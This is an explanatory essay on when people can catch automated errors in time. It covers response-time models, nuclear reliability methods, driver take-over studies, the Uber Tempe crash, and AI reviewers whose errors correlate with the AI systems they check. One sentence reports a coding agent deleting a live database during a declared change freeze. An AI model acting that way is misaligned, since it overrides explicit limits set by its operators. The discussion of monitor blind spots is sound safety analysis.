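Someone with only one automated decision to check can still run out of time. Suppose a navigation system sends an ambulance towards a closed bridge, and the crew hears about the closure on the radio one minute before the last exit. They take 10 seconds to realise that the report is about their route, 15 to confirm it, 20 to choose another road, and 5 to start braking and signalling. The ambulance then needs 20 seconds to cross two lanes of traffic. The total is 70 seconds, so the crew misses the exit even though they made no mistake.

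Those 70 seconds are the crew's required time, from noticing the problem to the correction taking effect. The window in this example runs up to the exit because the 70 seconds already include the lane change, which shouldn't count twice. A louder radio could shorten only the first 10 seconds.

### How often is a person too late?

Another crew might need 50 seconds, and the same crew might need 90 on a bad night. The useful number is therefore a probability:

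P(failure) = P(*R* > *W*),

where *R* is the required time and *W* is the intervention window.

Response times usually bunch together at the fast end and trail off slowly at the other, because nobody can respond in less than no time but a few people take very long. A lognormal distribution has this shape. If *m* is the median time and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times, then

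P(*R* > *W*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*W*/*m*) / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The first column of results below uses a median of 2.7 seconds and an *s* of 0.5. The other two change one of those numbers.

| Window | Too late, in the basic case | With a median of 4.05 seconds | With an *s* of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 42% | 73% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 11% | 34% | 19% |
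| 10 seconds | 0.4% | 4% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, although 2.7 seconds is close to what researchers have measured in drivers. With a three-second window, the wider spread hardly matters, because even typical people are often too late. With a ten-second window, the wider spread multiplies the failures by seven, because nearly all of them come from the slowest few people. An average response time is therefore a poor basis for a deadline that almost everyone has to meet.

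The window may also vary. If it has a median of five seconds and the same spread as the required time in the basic case, the failure rate rises from 11 to 19 percent. The extra failures occur when a slow person gets a short window.

The formula counts only people who run out of time, but someone who responds quickly and does the wrong thing also fails to stop the error.

### Minutes in a control room

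Nuclear engineers have estimated probabilities like these for decades, because they need to know how often operators will fail to diagnose an accident before it damages the reactor. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). It includes a curve showing how likely a control-room crew is to still not have diagnosed a problem a given number of minutes after the alarm.

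A simpler method, SPAR-H, reuses most of that curve. An analyst starts with a 1 percent chance of a wrong or missing diagnosis, then multiplies it by a number for each of eight factors, including available time, stress and training. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the time multipliers to THERP.

| Time for diagnosis | Chance of failure in THERP | SPAR-H category | SPAR-H multiplier |
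|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | Inadequate | Failure is certain |
| 10 minutes | 50% | None | None |
| 20 minutes | 10% | Barely adequate | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1% | Nominal | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 0.1% | Extra | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 0.01% | Expansive | 0.01 |

The values come from THERP's screening curve, which is deliberately pessimistic so that analysts can use it to find the tasks that need a closer look. For those tasks, the handbook has a second curve, with values a tenth as high from 20 minutes onwards.

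For the first half hour, THERP's screening curve has almost the same shape as the basic lognormal example above, but with a median of ten minutes. At twice the median time, the failure rate is 10 percent in THERP and 8 percent in the lognormal example. At three times the median, both are about 1 percent.

To estimate how often a crew fails to diagnose a problem, SPAR-H multiplies a base rate of 1 percent by 10 for barely adequate time and by 5 for extreme stress, which gives 50 percent. If the problem is also highly complex, another factor of 5 would raise the result to an impossible 250 percent. The method therefore applies a correction when three or more factors are unfavourable, which brings the result down to 72 percent.

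The definitions of the time categories are harder to defend. SPAR-H calls time "barely adequate" if the crew has about two-thirds of the average time required for the diagnosis, and gives this a failure rate of only 10 percent. If that average is accurate, most crews should be too late. With the spread in the basic case, a window of two-thirds of the median gives a failure rate of 79 percent. The two figures can agree only if analysts pad their estimates of the required time, and then the result depends on how much padding each analyst adds.

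Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, propose a multiplier of 50 for barely enough time, which would make the failure rate 50 percent. They point out that SPAR-H left out THERP's ten-minute value and that Boring and Blackman give no reason for this. They also criticize the guidelines for containing very little advice on estimating how long a task takes, which an analyst must know to choose a category.

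SPAR-H may also count a shortage of time twice. Laumann and Rasmussen cite a study in which analysts' ratings of available time and stress were correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis tasks. If the shortage causes the crew's stress, multiplying by both factors exaggerates its effect.

### How much of this is guesswork?

Many of the numbers in THERP and SPAR-H, two methods for estimating the probability of human error, come from expert judgement. According to a review by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, only a few of THERP's error probabilities have some basis in empirical evidence, and even those were probably adapted somewhat for nuclear plants. The rest are Swain and Guttmann's judgement, based on decades of studying how people work with machines. The developers of SPAR-H took what multipliers they could from THERP and used their judgement for the others. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that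 the factors these multipliers represent may not combine by multiplication or act independently of each other.

Simulators provide a firmer basis. A method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, bases its time curve on how quickly crews respond in simulated accidents, or on analysts' estimates where there is no such data. But it measures only whether a crew responds by a certain time. The NRC's reviewers note that it effectively assumes nobody will get the diagnosis wrong if they have long enough. That assumption doesn't account for a crew that confidently settles on the wrong fault early on.

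The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, separates being late from being wrong. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe the version for assessing events and plant conditions. An analyst estimates two distributions, one for the time available and one for the time required, and calculates the probability *Pt* that the second exceeds the first. The analyst then estimates *Pc*, the probability that people fail even with enough time, and combines them:

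P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *Pt*)(1 − *Pc*).

If *Pt* is 11 percent and *Pc* is 2 percent, the total is about 13 percent. A longer window that cuts *Pt* to 0.4 percent brings the total down to 2.4 percent. More time beyond that hardly helps, and the plant would do better to improve its displays or procedures.

This calculation is better than SPAR-H's, but people still have to supply its inputs. An NRC report on an earlier version of IDHEAS, for plants running at power, describes a model of uncertainty about time, but an expert panel supplied that version's error probabilities.

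The International HRA Empirical Study tested several of these methods against the performance of real crews. Fourteen crews dealt with simulated accidents on a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and teams of analysts used the methods to predict how the crews would do. In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and each crew had 20 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged generator. One crew missed the deadline. In a harder version, a second fault hid the usual radiation signals, and seven of the 14 crews missed a 25-minute deadline.

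THERP's screening curve would give a failure rate of between 1 and 10 percent at 25 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the crews had to isolate the leak as well as diagnose it. But the missing signals made far more difference than the extra five minutes, and a curve that depends only on time since the alarm can't account for that. The analysts' predictions also varied a lot between methods, and a later American study found large differences between teams using the same method.

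The numbers are probably good enough to distinguish tasks that operators will nearly always finish in time from tasks they usually won't, but they are too rough to show that one control room is twice as safe as another.

### Seconds at the wheel

Researchers have much more data on drivers. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control of an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, looking away from the road, or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning.

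Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers' times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, as they would if the times were lognormal. So if phone use adds a second to the average, designers should expect it to add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

Automation makes distraction more likely. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed experiments in which the car both steered and controlled its speed. Drivers reported about half the workload of manual driving and completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen. They were more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they had a reason to look for things on the road, but less aware if they were busy with something else.

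People also respond faster when they have less time. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers got a warning either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over with no emergency, some took about 2 seconds and one took nearly 26. The slowest driver probably didn't need that long, since nothing required a quick response.

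This complicates the formula, which works best if the time a person needs doesn't depend on the time available. Response times from an experiment with long warnings will overestimate how many drivers would respond too late to a short one. They also won't reflect the risk of hurrying, because a driver who swerves within two seconds without looking has responded in time but may still hit another car.

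UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision. If a driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop, although it may start sooner after a severe failure. In the basic case above, only 0.4 percent of drivers would miss a ten-second deadline. A driver who does miss it ends up in a stationary car, possibly in a traffic lane, which is dangerous but much less so than being in a car that stops steering. Aircraft designers also have to assume how quickly a pilot will respond, but an aircraft often can't stop safely if the pilot responds too late.

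### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

Most take-over studies measure the time until the driver touches the wheel, steers or brakes. A driver can do any of these before understanding what is going on.

In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each one was going. Their placement of the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

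Those viewers had nothing else to do, so a driver who also has to steer might take longer. But a driver can brake for a stopped lorry without knowing the speed of every car nearby. To change lanes around the lorry, the driver needs to know whether a car is coming up fast from behind.

In a 2016 study, Siby Samuel and colleagues found that drivers who took over from an automated system needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving all along. Steering can take even longer to stabilise. Drivers in a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues took about 35 to 40 seconds.

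A ten-second warning is therefore long enough for nearly everyone to take the wheel, but not for all of them to drive well. This matters most when the car hands over control because the traffic has become too complicated for it, since drivers also take longest to understand complicated traffic.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the test operator behind the wheel was supposed to intervene if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

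| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It kept changing the classification and never predicted that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
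| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The system was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Its predictions were wrong for more than four seconds, and the car gave the operator no sign of this.

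A car travelling at about 44 miles per hour needs roughly 28 metres to stop when it brakes hard on a dry road. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so a driver who started braking at least 1.4 seconds before the expected impact would have stopped in time. An alarm at the first detection would have given the operator 4.2 seconds to notice, diagnose, decide and press the brake. In the basic case, about 19 percent of people would still be too late, and everyone would be too late with 0.2 seconds of warning.

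The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to see Herzberg and avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down at her phone for much of the drive, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

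Uber relied on people to keep watching for failures that gave no warning, and people are bad at this. An alarm helps only if the system can detect that it is failing, which Uber's system couldn't do until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber deliberately added the one-second pause before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator during that second. A correction that comes too late to prevent harm can still reduce it. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact couldn't have prevented the collision, but it would have more than halved the impact speed of 39 miles per hour.

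### Too early or too late

Uber's engineers, like anyone who supervises a mostly automatic system, had to choose between acting on weak evidence, which means reacting to hazards that aren't there, and waiting for better evidence, which uses up the time to act.

Dekker and Woods studied this in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers to step in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods gave four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher the rules of this future system and a series of incidents to solve together.

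In one incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft in one of them lost its radio. It had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude signal had also failed. The group couldn't agree on how high it was or where it would go. Official procedure set rules for aircraft in this situation, but the pilot doubted that most crews would follow them.

One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, and another replied that this would be a "mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the aircraft in front might have sent them into others still choosing their own paths. Somebody suggested a general warning, but nobody knew what to tell the pilots. The controllers decided against every option and left the problem to the crews.

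Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers had to make three linked decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each. Controllers who intervene early have to cover many aircraft, because nobody yet knows which ones are in danger. That creates work and delays, and pilots who can see no problem may resist. Controllers who intervene late have time to instruct only a few aircraft, and they have to control those closely.

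The group had only six people, who worked from still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit, so the study can't show how often real controllers would freeze. But having no time limit made the task easier, if anything, and the group still couldn't agree on a plan.

It is hard to choose when to intervene because earlier warnings leave more time to act but can be less reliable. Suppose a conflict warning ten minutes ahead is right one time in ten and leaves the controller enough time to resolve every real conflict. A warning two minutes ahead is right eight times in ten, but the controller fails to resolve 5 percent of the real conflicts. Acting on 100 early warnings would resolve all ten real conflicts and cause 90 needless interventions. Waiting for the later warnings of those ten conflicts would cause an average of 2.5 needless interventions and half a failure. Acting early is therefore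 better only if a failure is more than 175 times as bad as a needless intervention.

A collision between airliners is far worse than 90 needless interventions, but those interventions take up a controller's attention, and one of them could create a new conflict. For a system that stops suspicious card payments, waiting could easily be the better choice, because a failure might cost a few hundred dollars and a needless intervention annoys a customer. Some failures do their damage before a person could notice them, which leaves no choice about when to intervene.

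An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone has to set the threshold at which it sounds. Dekker and Woods argue that it typically sounds too early or too late. They distinguish an anomaly, something unusual in the traffic, from an exception, a judgement that the people or machines in charge aren't handling it well. A computer can measure whether two aircraft are getting close, but it has much more difficulty judging whether the pilots have noticed and are about to turn.

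A supervisor could have more time to intervene if a machine reported that it was having increasing difficulty staying on target, rather than giving no warning until it could no longer do so. The supervisor could then investigate the problem before deciding whether to take over. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system might have told the operator that it couldn't identify an object ahead. But a car that reported every uncertain object would report many harmless ones, so its designer would still have to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a report.

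Experience may not teach supervisors when to step in. If a controller separates two aircraft early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether they would have collided. After enough of these apparently pointless interventions, controllers may start to wait longer. Dekker and Woods expect this drift to continue until a near miss frightens everyone into acting early again.

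## How do consequence, options and time combine?

Consequence, options and time combine by multiplication. If an automated system is wrong with probability *e*, a person catches an error with probability *c*, and an error that gets through costs *L*, the expected harm per decision is

*e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Consequence determines *L*, while options, review load and time mostly affect *c*. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2 percent are wrong, it makes 20 errors a day.

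| Share of errors caught | Errors that get through | Daily harm at $200 each | Daily harm at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | $800 | $80,000 |
| 30% | 14 | $2,800 | $280,000 |

Better checking saves $2,000 a day in the cheap case and $200,000 in the expensive one. At $250 a day per reviewer, the first saving pays for eight extra reviewers and the second for 800.

The formula is easy to misuse because changing one factor can change another. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and engineers cut its error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, so it makes five errors a day instead of 20. If reviewers used to catch 80 percent of errors but catch only 20 percent now that they rarely see one, four errors a day get through, the same as before. A drop that large would be extreme, but some drop is likely because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

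### A long list and a short deadline

Options and time affect each other because comparing options takes time. Suppose a dispatcher typically needs one minute to check a single recommended route and two minutes to compare several. Comparing gives the dispatcher a 90 percent chance of recognising a bad route, against 50 percent with only one route to look at. If response times follow a lognormal curve with an *s* of 0.5, as in the basic case for drivers, the chance of catching the error in time is:

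| Intervention window | One route | Several routes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 50% | 83% |
| 2 minutes | 46% | 45% |
| 1 minute | 25% | 7% |

The longer list is much better with four minutes, makes no real difference with two, and is much worse with one. These numbers are invented, but any longer list that helps people recognise errors and also slows them down will be worse than a shorter one below some time limit. A designer therefore needs to know the deadline before choosing the length of a list.

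### When the loss keeps growing

Many faults keep doing damage until somebody stops them, whereas the basic formula assumes that each error either gets through or doesn't, at a fixed cost. If a fault costs *r* dollars a day and runs for *T* days, the loss is *r* × *T*, so the average time to stop the fault replaces the probability of catching it in the formula.

Suppose a faulty rule causes ten wrong decisions out of 1,000 each day, and each does $200 of harm, for a total of $2,000 a day. As in the earlier sampling example, a reviewer who carefully checks 50 random cases a day has a 36 percent chance of finding the fault on any given day. On average, the reviewer finds it after 2.75 days, when the harm has reached about $5,500. A reviewer who checks only five cases a day takes about 23 days on average, and the harm reaches about $45,000. Both reviewers eventually find the fault, so the probability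 of catching it with no deadline is 100 percent for each and doesn't reflect the difference in harm.

Some losses also grow faster over time, as in a fire or a chemical reaction. Suppose a loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every minute. Half of operators stop it after two minutes, at $4,000, and the other half after eight minutes, at $256,000. The average loss is $130,000, but an estimate based on the average response time of five minutes would be only $32,000.

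### Why multiplying averages misleads

Using averages in the basic formula causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily decisions are hard and half are easy. The system gets 3.8 percent of the hard ones wrong, and reviewers catch a fifth of those errors. It gets 0.2 percent of the easy ones wrong, and reviewers catch all of those errors.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
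| Decisions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 3.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Errors that get through | 15.2 | 0 | 15.2 |

About 15 errors get through, rather than the eight the formula predicts from the average error rate of 2 percent and the average catch probability of 60 percent. The 60 percent figure gives easy and hard cases equal weight, but 19 of the 20 errors are in hard cases, and reviewers catch only 24 percent of all errors. An office could easily make this mistake if it planted equal numbers of fake errors in easy and hard files and measured how many its staff found.

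Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the gap, which he credits to work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985 on software failures. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the system gets case *x* wrong, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. Then

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over all cases. The covariance is positive if the cases on which the system tends to fail are also the ones on which the checker does. In the example, the product of the averages is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The hard cases are 0.018 above the average error rate and 0.4 above the average miss rate, and the easy cases are below both by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.018 × 0.4 = 0.0072. The sum is 0.0152, or 15.2 errors per 1,000 decisions. The formula assumes that the case itself is the only thing linking the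 two failures.

Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem with a ratio, ρ, which is the actual escape rate divided by the rate that the averages predict. Here ρ is 0.0152 / 0.008 = 1.9. Dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors (76 percent) by its miss rate on independently planted errors (40 percent) gives the same ratio, and these miss rates are easier to measure. A ratio of 1 means that the system and the checker fail independently.

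The loss can vary with difficulty too. If an error costs $20,000 in a hard case and $200 in an easy one, the average is $10,100, and multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about $81,000 of harm a day. The true figure is $304,000. If errors cost $200 in hard cases and $20,000 in easy ones, the estimate is the same but the true figure is about $3,000. An organisation that has only the averages can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

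### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Most of the direct evidence on correlated errors comes from software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee attribute such shared failures to inputs that are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

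Ghanem is mainly concerned with AI models that check other AI models' code. He expects the correlation to be stronger there because the models learned from much of the same material. He cites two preprints from 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues combined the answers of five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent models would have given. Extra checkers still helped, and in the first study a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

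Better models may not solve this. Ghanem also cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, who found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If a company replaces both its coding model and its reviewing model with stronger ones, the coding model could make fewer errors, but the reviewing model might miss a larger share of them.

A person has a different education from a language model, and Ghanem expects the person to miss different things. But he argues that people lose much of this independence if they read the machine's answer before forming their own. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested with his ratio, and his paper contains no new experiment. The closest evidence he cites is a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was secure.

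*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested something similar with simulated air traffic control. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more advanced kind took over more of the task. When the advanced automation failed, reliable highlighting could help participants notice. When the highlighting also failed, more participants missed the advanced automation's failure than when they had no highlighting, apparently because they had used the highlighting to decide where to look.

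People can also treat one piece of evidence as two. Suppose a doctor and a program both detect a tumour on the same blurred scan. If the doctor counts the program's answer as a second opinion, the doctor will become too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this error in a mathematical model. In the model, when the person and the AI rely on very similar information, an AI that is even slightly more capable than the person does better alone than the two do together. If their information overlaps only moderately, the AI has to be clearly more capable to do better alone. These results depend on assumptions about how people combine evidence, so they don't settle when a hospital should stop having doctors review the program's answers.

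### How car engineers combine the factors

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 uses a single grade to combine consequence with people's ability to intervene. Engineers rate one malfunction in one driving situation on three scales.

| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | |
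| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm | At least 90% can | Fewer than 90% can | |

Each scale also has a zero, used for example when a malfunction injures nobody, and a malfunction rated zero on any scale needs no safety level. Otherwise, a table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The table gives the same result as adding the ratings, where a total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

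Suppose a lane-keeping system suddenly steers a car towards oncoming traffic on a two-way road. A head-on crash can kill, so the severity is S3. Many drivers spend over a tenth of their time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. If the system turns the wheel too hard for most people to resist, the controllability is C3, and the three numbers add up to 10, which gives level D. If engineers limit the steering force and tests confirm that at least 99 percent of drivers can hold the car in its lane, the controllability rating falls to C1 and the malfunction drops to level B.

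Adding the ratings is roughly the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, because each step on the exposure or controllability scale represents a factor of about ten. The standard therefore resembles the expected-harm formula, except that it leaves out *e*, the probability of the malfunction, and uses the grade to decide how small *e* has to be. At level D, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

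Grading each driving situation separately also avoids some of the problems with averages, because engineers can't offset a deadly failure on a motorway with a harmless one in a car park. But the controllability rating combines time, distraction and everything else about the driver into one judgement. A driver who has barely touched the wheel for six months may react more slowly than the people in the test, in which case the malfunction should have been given a higher class.

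### Who should decide, the person or the machine?

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also advised designers to consider risk and available time when deciding how much to automate. They accepted high levels of automation for low-risk decisions, partly because people who have to make every trivial decision have less attention for the important ones. They also accepted it for decisions that leave too little time for a person to respond, even when the stakes are high. The usual example is a nuclear reactor that shuts itself down. They wanted a person to make high-risk decisions when there is enough time. In air traffic control, for instance, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option. They accepted more automation for gathering and analysing information, as long as it is reliable.

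*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of missed failures and false alarms, which similarly concluded that a machine may be the better choice to handle a failure when time is critical, and a person in most other cases.

Whether a machine or a person should respond to a failure depends on the time available, because a deadline lowers the person's catch probability. Suppose a machine responds correctly to 80 percent of failures at once, and a person would respond correctly to 95 percent if there were no deadline. The person does better only if their chance of responding too late is below 16 percent. With the same spread of response times as before, that requires a window at least 1.65 times as long as the person typically needs. If the person typically needs one minute, the machine should handle any failure with a window shorter than about 100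 seconds.

If a failure causes the same loss whether a person or a machine is responsible, the size of that loss cancels out of the calculation. High stakes are then a reason to use whichever is better, or both, but not in themselves a reason to prefer a person. That preference needs another argument, such as that machine errors tend to be larger or that somebody has to answer for the decision.

### Ghanem's five criteria

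Ghanem's rules for AI in software security are more detailed. He rates an action by its consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Verifiability means that something other than the acting model can check the result, such as a mathematical proof, a fixed test or a model whose errors are close to independent. Adversarial exposure means that an attacker can shape the information the machine acts on. The ratings determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have.

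| What the machine may do | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Quick automatic undo, low consequence, independent check, little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate alerts |
| Act within limits set in advance, with a veto and audits | Easy undo or an independent check, and too little time for review; or one condition for acting alone is missing | Blocking a suspicious connection for a limited time |
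| Act after a person approves each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for review | Adding AI-written code that controls logins |
| Advise only | No independent check, and high consequence or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

People always decide some things, including the system's purpose and limits. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion. He mentions a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared change freeze. The instruction not to touch anything didn't prevent the deletion, but the data was recovered from a stored copy.

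Three of the five criteria match consequence and time, with reversibility rated separately. The number of options and review load are missing, although Ghanem says a high volume of decisions is a reason for more autonomy, because people who approve too many things stop checking them. He expects that when volume is high, auditing a random sample will catch more errors than approving every action, and he lists this among his untested hypotheses.

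The rules have some gaps and inconsistencies. A reversible, checkable action with high consequences and no exposure to attackers fits both the second and third rows if there is time for review. Ghanem also defines time-criticality as the window divided by the time a review takes, then calls it "high" when the window is short, even though a short window makes that ratio low. He lets each organisation decide what counts as high or low, so two companies could apply the same rules and give the same agent very different powers.

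Ghanem's advice differs most from that of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens when an action is urgent, irreversible and impossible to check. They would lean towards automating it, because no person can respond in time. Ghanem would not make the action available to the machine at all. Neither rule seems right in general, because the better choice depends on what happens if nobody acts. If an agent isn't allowed to delete a database, the database stays intact, but a car that has to wait for approval to brake will hit the obstacle ahead. Ghanem limits his framework to software and accepts that physical systems need separate treatment.

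### Perrow's argument about complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, while in a linear one they interact in a visible sequence, as on an assembly line. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads quickly to the next with little slack, while in a loosely coupled one people can pause or substitute something else.

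A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely becomes a disaster. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow put nuclear plants in the dangerous group of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their operators need freedom to investigate because no rulebook covers every interaction, but they have so little time that they also need to follow rules immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could meet both demands, and that society should abandon nuclear power.

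In the formula, complexity lengthens the time operators need, and tight coupling shortens the window they have. Suppose the window is four times as long as operators typically need, with the same spread of response times as before. Then only 0.3 percent of responses come too late. Doubling the time needed or halving the window raises that to 8 percent, and doing both raises it to 50 percent. Perrow didn't make this calculation, but it supports his view that the two properties are much worse together than either is alone.

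Perrow's stronger claim, that accidents in such systems are inevitable, is harder to test. Complexity and coupling have no agreed measures, so a system's failure can easily influence how complex people judge it to be. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations that had very few serious accidents, and credited training, redundancy and a willingness to let junior staff stop the work. Perrow's defenders can reply that a good record so far doesn't rule out an accident later. That is true of any record, so by this reasoning no safety record could disprove his claim.

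### Does more automation make failures worse?

Jamieson and Skraaning share Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they use it to question one of the best-known findings about automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, to test whether more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of a task or also handles later stages of it, such as choosing what to do.

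Kendall's tau measures how consistently performance changed with more automation across the conditions in each experiment. It is +1 if performance always improved, −1 if it always worsened and 0 if there was no trend. For routine performance, tau averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, it averaged −0.34 across nine. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though two of the 11 experiments that measured it found the opposite.

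The effect looked stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits the earlier finding that people recover better from wrong facts than from wrong recommendations. However, at most three of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 could easily change with more data.

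The method also gave two conditions the same rank unless the difference between them was statistically significant, and it counted a large difference no more than a small one. Tau can therefore indicate that more automation tends to make breakdowns worse, but not how much worse, so nobody can use these averages to calculate whether the routine benefits outweigh the harm from failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, with military personnel, more automation made routine performance worse. In another, with air traffic controllers, it had no measurable effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts grew out of years of simulator studies, which their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, traces back to 1997.

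*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested how the degree of automation affects licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator. Crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation improved the crews' awareness instead of reducing it, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear.

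Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, while the computer support went on working.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
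- There were only eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't reveal a trade-off.

The first objection seems the most serious. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when an aid itself fails, but an aid that works and helps operators find a broken valve should improve their response. The study is good evidence that computer support doesn't necessarily make professional crews less aware of their plant, but weak evidence about how they would cope if that support gave them a wrong instruction. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the critique misrepresented them on one point, and kept their sceptical conclusion.

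The 18 experiments provide little evidence about experts in complex workplaces, but that doesn't show that power stations are exempt from the effect. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open. A designer who has to decide now could reasonably assume that the effect exists and pay to rehearse breakdowns, since an unnecessary rehearsal costs far less than an accident.

### Which interactions have researchers tested?

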